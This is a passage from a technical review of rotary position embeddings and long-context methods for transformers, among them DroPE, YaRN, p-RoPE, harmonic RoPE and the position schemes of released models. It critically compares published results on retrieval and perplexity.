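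If a text repeats one token, all its keys are identical without rotation, so every score is equal whatever the matrices contain, and the gradient is exactly zero. Rotation gives identical keys different angles at different distances, so the gradient is not zero. Gelberg and colleagues extend the result without rotation to texts whose token vectors are similar but not identical. If the vectors entering the first layer differ from their running average by at most a small amount ε, the bias and its gradients stay below a constant times ε in every layer.

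They argue that real texts meet this condition early in training, because the random initial token vectors are all small and therefore close together. This is doubtful, because the proof uses the vectors after normalisation has scaled them all to the same, much greater length. Random vectors point in unrelated directions, so at that length they are no longer close together.

Their measurements are better evidence. In freshly initialised models, they computed the gradients towards two common attention patterns, attending to the current token and attending to the previous one. The gradients were smaller without rotation, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. This fits the proof by Barbero and colleagues that a single head without rotation cannot reliably attend to the previous token. *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026) also finds that training is slower without rotation, and reports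 sudden jumps in the loss, which normalising the queries and keys can reduce.

### Why rescaling shifts distant matches

Gelberg and colleagues also argue that rescaling cannot extend a model properly without training on long texts. If a pair never completes a turn, keeping its angles in the trained range requires slowing it by at least the extension factor s. Semantic heads rely most on these pairs. Slowing a pair by s changes its angle at distance Δ from θΔ to θΔ/s, so the change grows with distance.

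In an example with two heads of Qwen2.5-0.5B under YaRN with s = 2, the average attention pattern of the positional head barely changed, while attention in the semantic head moved between the tokens around a hidden fact.

The paper says that at least five pairs never complete a turn in a head with 32 pairs, a base of 10,000 and a trained length of 32,000 tokens. The correct number is two. Counting from 0, pair j has a frequency of 10^(−j/8) radians per token, and only pairs 30 and 31 fall below 2π/32,000, or 0.000196, the frequency needed to complete one turn over the trained length.

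| Pair | Frequency (radians per token) | Turns in 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.000316 | 1.61 |
| 29 | 0.000237 | 1.21 |
| 30 | 0.000178 | 0.91 |
| 31 | 0.000133 | 0.68 |

The error does not affect the argument, which needs only one such pair. The effect is also larger in the tested models. SmolLM, a small model with the same head size and base, has a trained length of 2,048 tokens, and 11 of its 32 pairs never complete a turn within that length.

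Their claim that shifted attention inevitably leads to failure is weaker. The shifted angles also occurred during the head's training, and a shift in attention in one head of one model need not be why a model misses a distant fact.

### Comparing YaRN with a shortened text

Gelberg and colleagues show that YaRN without fine-tuning makes little use of text beyond the model's trained length, L. They ran a rotary model with YaRN on texts of up to 2L tokens and compared it with the same model given only the last L tokens. Perplexity stayed steady in both cases, and neither version could retrieve facts that appeared before the last L tokens.

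Their scores for the 360-million-parameter SmolLM are also consistent with a model that reads only the last 2,048 tokens. They hid a fact at every depth in texts two, four and eight times the trained length. If such a model read those tokens perfectly, it would find the fact in 50, 25 and 12.5 percent of cases. With YaRN, SmolLM scored 48.3, 25.6 and 12.2 percent.

Low perplexity from a rescaled model without fine-tuning is therefore no evidence that it uses the whole text. The result does not apply to fine-tuned models, since Peng and colleagues' fine-tuned YaRN model retrieved passkeys almost perfectly at 131,072 tokens.

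### Dropping the rotation after training

Gelberg and colleagues propose to keep RoPE for its help with learning and then remove it. Their method, DroPE, has four steps:

1. Train a model with RoPE as usual, or take one that already exists.
2. Remove the rotation from every layer, so that attention scores come from the plain dot products of queries and keys.
3. Continue next-token training for a while at the original length, which they call recalibration.
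4. On longer texts, multiply the attention scores by a factor that grows with s.

The last step is necessary because removing the rotation prevents new angles but does not stop extra tokens from diluting attention. Dong and colleagues' NoPE model, which has no rotation, collapsed at only twice its trained length. The factor is 1 + 0.103 ln s for SmolLM and 1 + 0.412 ln s for the 494-million-parameter model. Gelberg and colleagues fit the coefficient of ln s by minimising perplexity on held-out texts of the target length, so the method needs some long text, but only to set this one number for each model.

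Timing matters. They removed the rotation from the 494-million-parameter model at different points in 16,000 training steps, always keeping the total the same.

| Rotation removed | Final perplexity at the trained length |
|---|---|
| From the start (NoPE) | 23.77 |
| After 8,000 steps | 22.42 |
| After 14,000 steps | 21.73 |
| Never (RoPE) | 21.72 |

A model trained without its rotation for only the last 2,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, predicts text as well as one that keeps it. NoPE's disadvantage at this length therefore seems to come from slow learning rather than a limit on what the network can compute. This is good evidence that a transformer doesn't need rotation at run time to predict the next token within the trained length.

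SmolLM, which had already trained on 600 billion tokens, regained more than 95 percent of its scores on short tests after fewer than 5 billion tokens of recalibration. After full recalibration, it averaged 53.4 over six multiple-choice tests, compared with 53.1 for the original. The average for a version with 1.7 billion parameters rose from 60.3 to 60.6.

These longer runs used a high learning rate, which made training unstable unless Gelberg and colleagues normalised the queries and keys. At lower learning rates, DroPE worked without this normalisation, so the normalisation is not the source of the gains. It may even be harmful, since Bertsch and colleagues found that normalising queries and keys reduces long-text ability.

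### How well DroPE handles longer texts

The next table shows retrieval at twice the trained length for the 494-million-parameter models, each trained on texts of 1,024 tokens. Every text contained four hidden key-number pairs. The model had to return the numbers for several keys, the number for one key, or all the numbers paired with one key. The figures are percentages of 500 trials.

| Model | Several keys | One key | All numbers under one key |
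|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with interpolation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with base change | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| RoPE with YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| ALiBi | 5.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| NoPE | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| Rotated local layers, unrotated global layers | 5.2 | 25.6 | 20.6 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

DroPE is best on all three tasks. Its lead over YaRN on the single-key task, 41.6 to 0.5 percent, is the most striking contrast but not the most informative, because YaRN scores much worse there than the base change does, and far below what we would expect from a model that could do the task but saw only a cut-off text. NoPE scores 36.2 percent on the same task, so most of DroPE's advantage there comes from having no rotation. On the task with several keys, NoPE scores only 9.2 percent, so DroPE's longer training with rotation seems to help. DroPE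 still fails more than half of the trials on every task.

DroPE keeps more of its accuracy than the other methods tested as texts get longer. On the single-fact test, it scored 74.9, 55.0 and 52.2 percent at two, four and eight times the length SmolLM was trained on. The next-best method at eight times the length, LongRoPE2, scored 16.5 percent.

Gelberg and colleagues recalibrated larger models on 20 billion tokens and tested them on three tasks from LongBench. The table gives the scores of Llama 2 7B.

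| Method | Questions on long documents | Questions that combine facts | Summaries of government reports | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.3 | 10.4 | 32.4 | 20.0 |
| Base change | 21.8 | 10.9 | 32.9 | 21.9 |
| YaRN | 23.1 | 7.7 | 26.7 | 19.1 |
| DroPE | 25.9 | 12.9 | 39.5 | 26.1 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM shows a smaller lead, with an average of 21.5 for DroPE and 18.5 for the base change.

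The choice of tasks somewhat exaggerates DroPE's advantage. On four LongBench tasks and the single-fact test, the small SmolLM averaged 30.5 with DroPE and 19.9 with YaRN, but over all of LongBench the averages were 13.8 and 13.1. The gains on questions about long documents also depend on length. Below 4,000 tokens, DroPE scored 32.8 and both rescaling methods scored about 34. Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, DroPE scored 30.1 and the better rescaling method scored 21.6.

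A larger problem is that the DroPE models were trained on billions of additional tokens and the rescaled models on none, so the comparison does not show that DroPE beats a rescaled model that has been fine-tuned. Llama 2 was recalibrated on 20 billion tokens, about 25 times as many as Chen and colleagues needed to make LLaMA 7B retrieve passkeys at 32,768 tokens with interpolation, although each DroPE token took less compute because the texts were shorter. The models compared are also small or old, with Llama 2 dating from 2023.

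### Later tests of DroPE

In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) compared YaRN and DroPE when both use long training texts. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in which three of every four layers are recurrent. A recurrent layer carries a running state from token to token, whereas an attention layer compares every token with the earlier ones. They then extended the model to longer texts by training it on 100 billion tokens with either YaRN or DroPE. The table gives RULER scores for both versions and for Olmo 3 7B, a similar model without recurrent layers.

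| Model | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 with YaRN | 95.8 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid with YaRN | 92.8 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid with DroPE | 92.2 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

DroPE is 8 points better at 64,000 tokens and up to 1.6 points worse at 16,000 tokens and below. This comparison answers the complaint about untrained rival methods, and the developers chose DroPE for the released model. But that model also has recurrent layers, which process tokens in order and so supply information about position. Merrill and colleagues suggest that this makes their design especially suitable for DroPE. The result shows that attention layers can work without rotation when another part of the network keeps track of order, but not how a pure transformer would perform after the same training.

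DroPE has also spread to larger models, though with little new evidence of its benefit. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a report on training a 120-billion-parameter model, adopts it to handle long texts but relies on Gelberg and colleagues' results as evidence that it helps.

*Massive Activations in DroPE*, a small, informal experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, compares Llama 2 7B before and after DroPE. It reports that a few very large values dominate the queries of the original model and that this concentration is much weaker after DroPE. Disrupting the large values breaks the original model but only degrades the modified one. This fits Barbero and colleagues' view that the rotation causes vector length to gather in certain pairs. It also implies that recalibration changes how the model matches content as well as how it tracks order, though the experiment covers only one model.

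### Stopping only the slow pairs

A less drastic option is to stop rotating the slowest pairs and keep rotating the rest. Barbero and colleagues call this p-RoPE, where p is the fraction of pairs that still rotate. Positional heads can still use the fast pairs, and the unrotated pairs match content equally well at any distance. They trained Gemma 2B models for 10,000 steps on Wikipedia and, separately, on FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers. The table gives perplexity on held-out texts.

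| Pairs that rotate | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (NoPE) | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| Fastest quarter | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| Fastest three quarters | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Slowest three quarters | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| All, base 10,000 | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| All, base 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |

Stopping the slowest quarter of the pairs does no harm and may help a little. Barbero and colleagues describe it as an improvement, but the gain over full rotation is half a percent on Wikipedia and almost nothing on FlanV2. Stopping the fastest quarter also gives slightly lower perplexity than full rotation on Wikipedia, so differences of this size are weak support for their theory. A clearer result is that rotating only the fastest quarter closes most of the gap between NoPE and RoPE, even though the slowest of those pairs completes a turn about every 58 tokens.

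The experiment is also relevant to longer texts, although Barbero and colleagues lacked the resources to test them. A Gemma 2B head has 128 pairs, of which 28 never complete a turn in 8,192 tokens. All 28 are among the 32 that p-RoPE stops when p is 0.75, so every pair that still rotates has gone through every angle in training. A longer text would produce new combinations of angles, but no new angle in any single pair. Liu, Yan and colleagues' results from removing the incomplete pairs from Llama 2 suggest that this would help. The Wikipedia test provides little evidence about the effect of distance, because the average article in the set has about 3,200 bytes, or fewer than 1,000 tokens.

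Other training runs also indicate that much of the rotation is dispensable at the trained length. *Fractional Rotation* finds that rotating as few as 10 percent of the dimensions can match full RoPE in training speed and final loss, depending on the model and the text length. In *Beyond Real*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained models of 376 and 776 million parameters on texts of 4,000 tokens, rotating either all of the dimensions or only a quarter of them. On Wikipedia text, both larger models had a perplexity of 14.8, while the smaller ones had 19.9 with full rotation and 19.2 with partial. Full rotation scored slightly higher on average across nine short tests, by 0.4 points in the smaller model and 1.1 in the larger.

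These results seem better than the one in the table's fastest-quarter row, probably because partial rotation usually spreads the whole range of speeds over the dimensions it rotates, while p-RoPE keeps only the fast speeds. If so, having a few rotated pairs at each of several speeds matters more than having many rotated pairs.

### Rotating only within a short window

A model can also use rotation in only some layers. In the usual mixed design, local layers rotate their queries and keys, and each token attends only to a short stretch of recent text, called a sliding window. Global layers attend to the whole text without rotation. The distances that rotation encodes therefore never exceed the window, however long the text becomes.

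In *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs*, Huo and Li (2026) try to make the local rotation independent of text length. Their small model has six local layers with a window of 256 tokens and two global layers without rotation. Periodic RoPE restarts the position indices every 256 tokens, which gives wrong distances between tokens on opposite sides of a restart. For example, a query at position 260 gets index 4 while a key at position 250 keeps index 250, so their distance becomes −246 instead of 10.

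Harmonic periodic RoPE removes the error by choosing the frequencies

θ = 2πm / 256, with m a whole number from 1 to 48

In the harmonic version of RoPE, each pair of dimensions completes a whole number of turns in 256 tokens, so the distances −246 and 10, which differ by 256, give the same rotation. Huo and Li confirmed this in trained models by shifting the restart point, which changed attention scores by as much as 23 with periodic RoPE and by about a millionth with the harmonic version.

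The models were trained on texts of 768 tokens and tested on texts of up to about 16,000. At that length, perplexity on held-out text was 8.1 with periodic RoPE and 7.2 with harmonic RoPE, compared with 62.9 for ordinary RoPE and 20.7 for YaRN. In a passkey test with eight possible answers, where guessing gives 12.5 percent, periodic and harmonic RoPE both scored at least 99 percent in English and Chinese, while ordinary RoPE scored 13 and 14 percent. The restart error had little effect on retrieval.

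Huo and Li attribute the failure of ordinary RoPE to positions beyond the training range, but RoPE depends only on the distances between tokens. In a window of 256 tokens, no distance exceeds 255, and training on 768 tokens covers all of them. Longer texts therefore produce no new relative rotations in the local layers, and the global layers use no rotation. Harmonic RoPE is itself ordinary RoPE with different frequencies, since restarting its indices changes nothing. The large gap between the two must come from something else, such as the choice of frequencies, a difference in the implementation or chance differences between training runs.

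The gap also shrinks with a little more training. After a second stage on texts of 1,536 tokens, YaRN's perplexity on the held-out text was 7.1, the same as periodic RoPE's, though the new versions still did much better on a novel. The experiment shows that a small model can find a passkey at about 21 times its trained length with rotation confined to 256 tokens, but not that repeating the angles makes this possible.

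### What mixed designs do to retrieval

Mixed designs may change how a model finds information as well as how far it can reach. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, examined this with pairs of prompts that list objects and their boxes, then ask which box holds a given object. They copied the model's internal vector from one prompt into the other and recorded how the answer changed. Some changes showed that the vector carried a place in the list, such as "first", and others that it carried content, either the object's name or the answer itself.

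Enouen and Galhotra divide the number of cases that follow position by the number that follow content. This ratio was at least 0.59 in 13 released models with RoPE in every layer, and at most 0.53 in nine models that vary the rotation between layers. The two ranges don't overlap, but the gap is small and the models differ in many ways besides rotation.

A controlled comparison is more informative. It used models with 665 million parameters, trained with the same settings on 100 billion tokens in texts of 16,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of cases of each type.

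| Design | Follow place | Follow content | Unclassified | Ratio of place to content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers global and rotated | 17.6 | 58.2 | 24.1 | 0.30 |
| Half the layers local, all rotated | 19.4 | 48.7 | 31.9 | 0.40 |
| Half the layers local, only those rotated | 10.0 | 70.0 | 20.0 | 0.14 |

Local windows alone do not reduce the reliance on position, but removing the rotation from the global layers halves it. The pattern was the same after further training on texts of 32,000 tokens. The models are small, and the table covers only one task, which favours content in all three designs. Still, the last two rows differ only in the rotation in the global layers, so it is fairly clear that the rotation causes the difference between them. Tests of the models' internal vectors suggest that the mixed design represents an item's position in a list less accurately.

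The same trade-off appears on long texts. Enouen and Galhotra find that the mixed design does better at retrieving several facts and answering questions, but worse at telling similar keys apart. We would expect this loss from matching by content alone, because entries that look alike can sometimes be distinguished only by their order. Gelberg and colleagues' retrieval tests would not detect such a loss in DroPE, because the model has to return the number under a key or all of the key's numbers, but never the third or the latest one.

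## What released models do with long text, images and parallel text

Developers of released models have mostly kept the rotation and limited where it applies. Meta raised the base of Llama 2 to 1,000,000 for Code Llama (2023) and started Llama 3 (2024) with a base of 500,000. The table gives the position settings of five later open models.

| Model | Base | Rescaling | Longest training texts (tokens) | Advertised length (tokens) | What the model leaves unrotated |
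|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (Google, 2025) | 10,000 in local layers, 1,000,000 in global layers | Interpolation, s = 8, global layers only | 128,000 | 128,000 | Nothing |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta, 2025) | 500,000 | Attention temperature for long inputs | 256,000 | 10 million | Every fourth layer |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba, April 2025) | 1,000,000 | Optional YaRN, s = 4 | 32,768 | 131,072 | Nothing |
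| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, 2025) | 150,000 | YaRN, s = 32 | Not stated | 131,072 | Nothing |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek, 2026) | 10,000 and 160,000 | YaRN, s = 16 | 1 million | 1 million | Seven eighths of each head's coordinates |

*Short Data, Long Context* lists the base and advertised length of Llama 4 Scout. The developer's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the training lengths for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The bases and rescaling for that model come from a copy of its settings on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. NVIDIA's software for the same model family has the same two bases.

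In Gemma 3, Google rescaled the rotary embeddings only in the global layers, which need it for long texts. Five out of six layers are local, with a window of 1,024 tokens, and Google left their base at 10,000. Attention heads that depend on exact neighbours can work in these local layers as if the context had not been extended.

Alibaba recommends YaRN for Qwen3 only when inputs are longer than 32,768 tokens, because it can lower quality on shorter ones. Quality on short texts also fell in the fine-tuning experiments.

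Llama 4 Scout has the widest gap between training and advertised length, with an advertised length 39 times that of its longest training texts. An advertised length is the longest input a model accepts, but the RULER results showed that a model may not use inputs that long well.

### How DeepSeek-V4 reaches a million tokens

DeepSeek changed the attention computation as well as the positions. Its model merges the stored vectors of neighbouring tokens into single entries. One type of layer merges tokens in groups of four, and each query attends to the 1,024 entries that match it best. Another type merges tokens in groups of 128, and each query attends to all the entries. The two types alternate through most of the network, and both also attend to the latest 128 tokens unmerged.

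Merging reduces the dilution of attention in long texts. Suppose again that the evidence for an answer has a score of 10 and everything else scores 0. Among a million separate tokens, the evidence would get about 2 percent of the weight. In a layer that merges every 128 tokens, a million-token text leaves about 8,300 entries, and the evidence would get 73 percent if its entry kept the same score. The score may change, since that entry also has to represent 127 other tokens.

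Each head also has a learned number that the softmax treats as the score of an extra, empty token. This empty token works as an attention sink. Unlike an opening token, it has no position, so it cannot move out of the trained range.

The model rotates only the last 64 of the 512 coordinates in each head, so 32 pairs rotate and 224 stay fixed. Unlike p-RoPE, it spreads the full range of speeds over the rotating pairs. The slowest rotating pair completes a turn in about 47,000 tokens with a base of 10,000, and in about 690,000 tokens with a base of 160,000. Training on texts of a million tokens therefore covers every angle of every pair, even before rescaling.

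The larger base probably applies to the merged entries, since it is named "compress_rope_theta" in the settings. This base is 16 times the smaller one and close to the 175,000 that the base-change formula gives for an extension factor of 16.

### Rotating the values

To save memory, DeepSeek-V4 uses one stored vector as both key and value. Ordinary RoPE rotates keys but not values, so here the rotation meant for the key also turns the value. The output of attention would then depend on absolute positions. DeepSeek corrects this by rotating the output backwards. If the stored vector stands at index n, it has turned through nθ. After the model has added up the weighted vectors for a query at index m, it turns the sum through −mθ. Each vector's contribution has then turned through

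nθ − mθ = −Δθ

which again depends only on distance. The difference from ordinary RoPE is that distance now affects what a token contributes as well as how much weight it gets.

*RoVE* (García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers, 2026) tested this change alone by training models with separate keys and values on texts of 1,024 tokens, with and without rotated values. The table gives perplexity for the larger models, which have 354 million parameters.

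| Method | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 15.64 | 293 | 840 | 1,631 |
| Rotated values | 15.52 | 134 | 311 | 584 |
| RoPE with YaRN | 15.64 | 16.05 | 48.6 | 271 |
| Rotated values with YaRN | 15.52 | 15.78 | 18.4 | 125 |

Rotating the values helps a little at the trained length and much more beyond it, but it doesn't prevent the failure. Combining it with YaRN works well up to about four times the trained length. This result is cleaner than any comparison between released models because only one thing changed. However, the models are tiny compared with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters.

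### How much of a million tokens is usable

DeepSeek tested its models, and two from other companies, on inputs of up to a million tokens. In MRCR, the model must find a reply by its order among similar ones, so the test covers order as well as retrieval. DeepSeek considers its other test, CorpusQA, closer to real use. The table gives scores out of 100 at a million tokens.

| Model | MRCR | CorpusQA |
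|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 | 71.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.3 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, maximum reasoning | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no reasoning | 44.7 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, maximum reasoning | 78.7 | 60.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no reasoning | 37.5 | 15.5 |

DeepSeek's report describes its models' MRCR results as stable up to 128,000 tokens and visibly weaker beyond that. DeepSeek ran these tests itself, on its own product and two competitors', so the results are not independent. Still, even the best model got more than a quarter of the CorpusQA questions wrong, so a million-token window does not guarantee that a model can use all of it reliably.

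Such scores are hard to attribute to the position encoding. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's MRCR score nearly doubles when it writes out its reasoning before it answers, even though its rotation stays the same. A model that reasons can list the candidate replies and count them, which makes up for some of what a single pass of attention misses.

Later training can matter just as much. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide to running the model, the official release keeps the structure of the preview described in the report but scores 62.7 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, compared with 12.8 for the preview. Because scores can change this much with the architecture held fixed, differences between companies' models are weak evidence about position methods. Gemma 3, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V4 differ in training data, size, attention design and later training, as well as in how they apply RoPE.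 Released models show that RoPE can support very long inputs with enough adjustment and long training texts, but not which adjustment was necessary.

### Images and video

A position can be something other than a token's place in a text, such as a patch's place in an image. A vision-language model cuts an image into a grid of patches and treats each patch as a token. Numbering the patches in reading order misrepresents the distances between them. In a grid 40 columns wide, a patch and the one directly below it are 40 indices apart, while the last patch of a row and the first patch of the next are one index apart, though they sit at opposite edges of the image.

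Alibaba's Qwen2-VL (2024) therefore gives each token three indices, one each for time, height and width. It also divides the dimension pairs into three groups, and each group rotates by one of the indices. The attention score becomes

score = Σ_time (A_j cos θ_jΔt + B_j sin θ_jΔt) + Σ_height (A_j cos θ_jΔh + B_j sin θ_jΔh) + Σ_width (A_j cos θ_jΔw + B_j sin θ_jΔw)

where Δt, Δh and Δw are the distances in time, rows and columns. A text token has three equal indices, so between text tokens the formula reduces to ordinary RoPE.

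Suppose a prompt has five text tokens, then an image of three rows and four columns, then more text. The indices are:

| Token | Time | Height | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last text token before the image | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Patch in row 1, column 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch in row 1, column 4 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Patch in row 3, column 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| First text token after the image | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The two patches in column 4 differ only in height, by 2, so their rotations differ only in the height pairs. Text after the image resumes one above the image's largest index. The twelve patches use four indices, and a grid of 30 rows and 40 columns would use 40 instead of the 1,200 needed for one index per patch, so images use little of the trained position range. In a video, the time index rises from frame to frame. Qwen2.5-VL (2025) ties this index to seconds, so the spacing between frames matches elapsed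 time even when the sampling rate changes.

The original scheme's weakness is how it divides the frequencies among time, height and width. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL has 64 pairs per head and a base of 1,000,000. Time gets the 16 fastest pairs, height the next 24 and width the 24 slowest. The slowest time pair completes a turn every 160 steps, so no time pair tracks position across a long video the way slow pairs do across a long text. The width pairs, in contrast, turn too slowly. Even the fastest turns by only 0.00018 radians per column, which is less than half a degree across 40 columns. The rotation therefore barely distinguishes the left edge of an image from the right, and the model has to rely on location information that the image encoder put into the patch vectors.

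Qwen3-VL (2025) assigns the pairs to time, height and width in turn, starting with the fastest, so each direction now has both fast and slow pairs. With this model's base of 5,000,000, the fastest width pair turns by about 0.6 radians per column. Alibaba credits the change with better modelling of long videos. The arithmetic makes this plausible, but the company also changed the training data and replaced the time-based indices with written timestamps, so the model's scores do not measure the effect of the new division.

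### Moving stored text to a new place

If many prompts include the same document, a program could save work by reusing the document's stored keys and values, but the document may start at a different index in each prompt. RoPE makes the correction easy because turning a vector through jθ and then through (j′ − j)θ is the same as turning it through j′θ. *Accelerating Language Model Workflows with Prompt Choreography* (2025) uses this rule to reposition stored messages. To move a key from index 200 to index 5,200 in the head with four pairs, a program turns the pairs by 5,000, 500, 50 and 5 radians. The values need no change because ordinary RoPE doesn't rotate them.

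Rotating a stored key corrects its position exactly, but not its content. In every layer after the first, a token's key depends on the tokens it has already attended to. If the model processed the document by itself, the stored keys contain nothing from the rest of the new prompt. They match the keys the model would compute in that prompt only if the document could not attend to anything before it.

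Ma, Wang and Lan (2024), in *Block-Attention for Efficient Prefilling*, trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to work under this restriction. Each prompt consists of retrieved passages followed by a question. Each passage attends only to itself, and the question attends to everything. They store each passage as if it began at index 0 and rotate its keys to their place in the prompt when needed. The fine-tuning data included 20,000 questions with ten passages each. They trained the model on every example both with isolated passages and with ordinary attention. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on HotpotQA and the average over four question-answering tests.

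| Version | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, fine-tuned on the same data | 74.8 | 71.3 |
| Isolated passages, no training for isolation | 42.1 | 50.0 |
| Isolated passages, fine-tuned | 72.3 | 70.0 |
| Isolated passages, fine-tuned, keys not moved | 69.9 | 68.1 |
| Fine-tuned model, ordinary attention | 75.2 | 71.8 |

Isolating the passages lowered scores by 21 points even though every key had the right rotation, and about 800 steps of fine-tuning recovered nearly all of the loss. Ma and colleagues report a remaining gap of at most one point on each test, but the gap on HotpotQA is 2.5 points. The fine-tuned model could still use ordinary attention. With a 32,000-token prompt, using stored passages cut the time to the first token of the answer from 3,638 milliseconds to 45.

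In the version whose keys were not moved, every passage apparently keeps the indices it had in storage, starting from 0. Ten passages therefore share the same range, and their order is lost. After fine-tuning, this lowered the score by only two points on average, although the model sometimes produced degenerate text. The order of the passages doesn't matter for a question that one passage answers, but the loss would probably be much larger if the model had to find the latest of several statements. None of the four tests was designed to measure this.

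Ma and colleagues divided the text into blocks by simple rules, such as one block per passage. A later paper, *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation* (2026), aims to automate this step and to replace part of the fine-tuning with distillation.

### Several copies writing at once

Shifted positions can also work without fine-tuning. In *Hogwild! Inference*, Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues (2025) ran several copies of one model on the same problem and let each copy attend to the others' text while they were still writing it. Each copy orders the shared text differently, with the prompt and finished paragraphs first, the other copies' current paragraphs next, and its own current paragraph last so that it can continue from there.

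The same stored token therefore needs a different index for each worker. If the common text has 1,000 tokens, worker A has written 200 more and worker B has written 300, the next token for either worker has index 1,500. In A's arrangement, B's paragraph starts at 1,000 and A's own at 1,300. In B's arrangement, A's paragraph starts at 1,000 and B's own at 1,200. The first token that A wrote is therefore 200 positions before A's next token but 500 before B's.

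Rotating thousands of stored keys for every worker at every step would be slow. Rodionov and colleagues instead store each block as if it started at index 0 and rotate the query, which is a single vector. For a block that starts at index i, they rotate the query to its own index minus i. If B's query is at index 1,500, the program rotates it to index 500 for A's paragraph, which starts at 1,000, and to index 300 for B's own paragraph, which starts at 1,200. This gives the same dot products as rotating the keys.

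These arrangements contradict each other because, in each worker's view, its own paragraph comes after the other's. The models were not trained on anything like this, but QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, solved more of 817 hard mathematics questions with two workers than with one, for the same number of sequential steps. Three and four workers did better still. A single worker in the new format was about as accurate as ordinary generation, so the gain comes from working in parallel, not from the new prompt. On one graphics processor, with 4,096 tokens, one worker produced 19.7 tokens per second, two produced 36.1 and four 69.1.

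The contrast with Block-Attention, where the untrained model lost 21 points, probably comes from what the stored tokens had attended to. A worker's tokens attend to the prompt and to the other workers' text as the worker writes them, so their keys and values reflect the shared problem. The retrieved passages in Block-Attention had attended only to themselves. The models also differ in size, which matters because Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion parameters, and to a lesser extent those with 4 billion, strayed from the task when they worked in parallel.

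With six workers, QwQ-32B was more accurate than with fewer workers at small budgets, but it levelled off at a lower final accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues did not apply YaRN, and they suspect that six workers fill the shared text so quickly that it exceeds the length on which Alibaba trained the model. They say the prompt or the type of problem could also be responsible. They did not run the test with YaRN, which would help to decide between these explanations.
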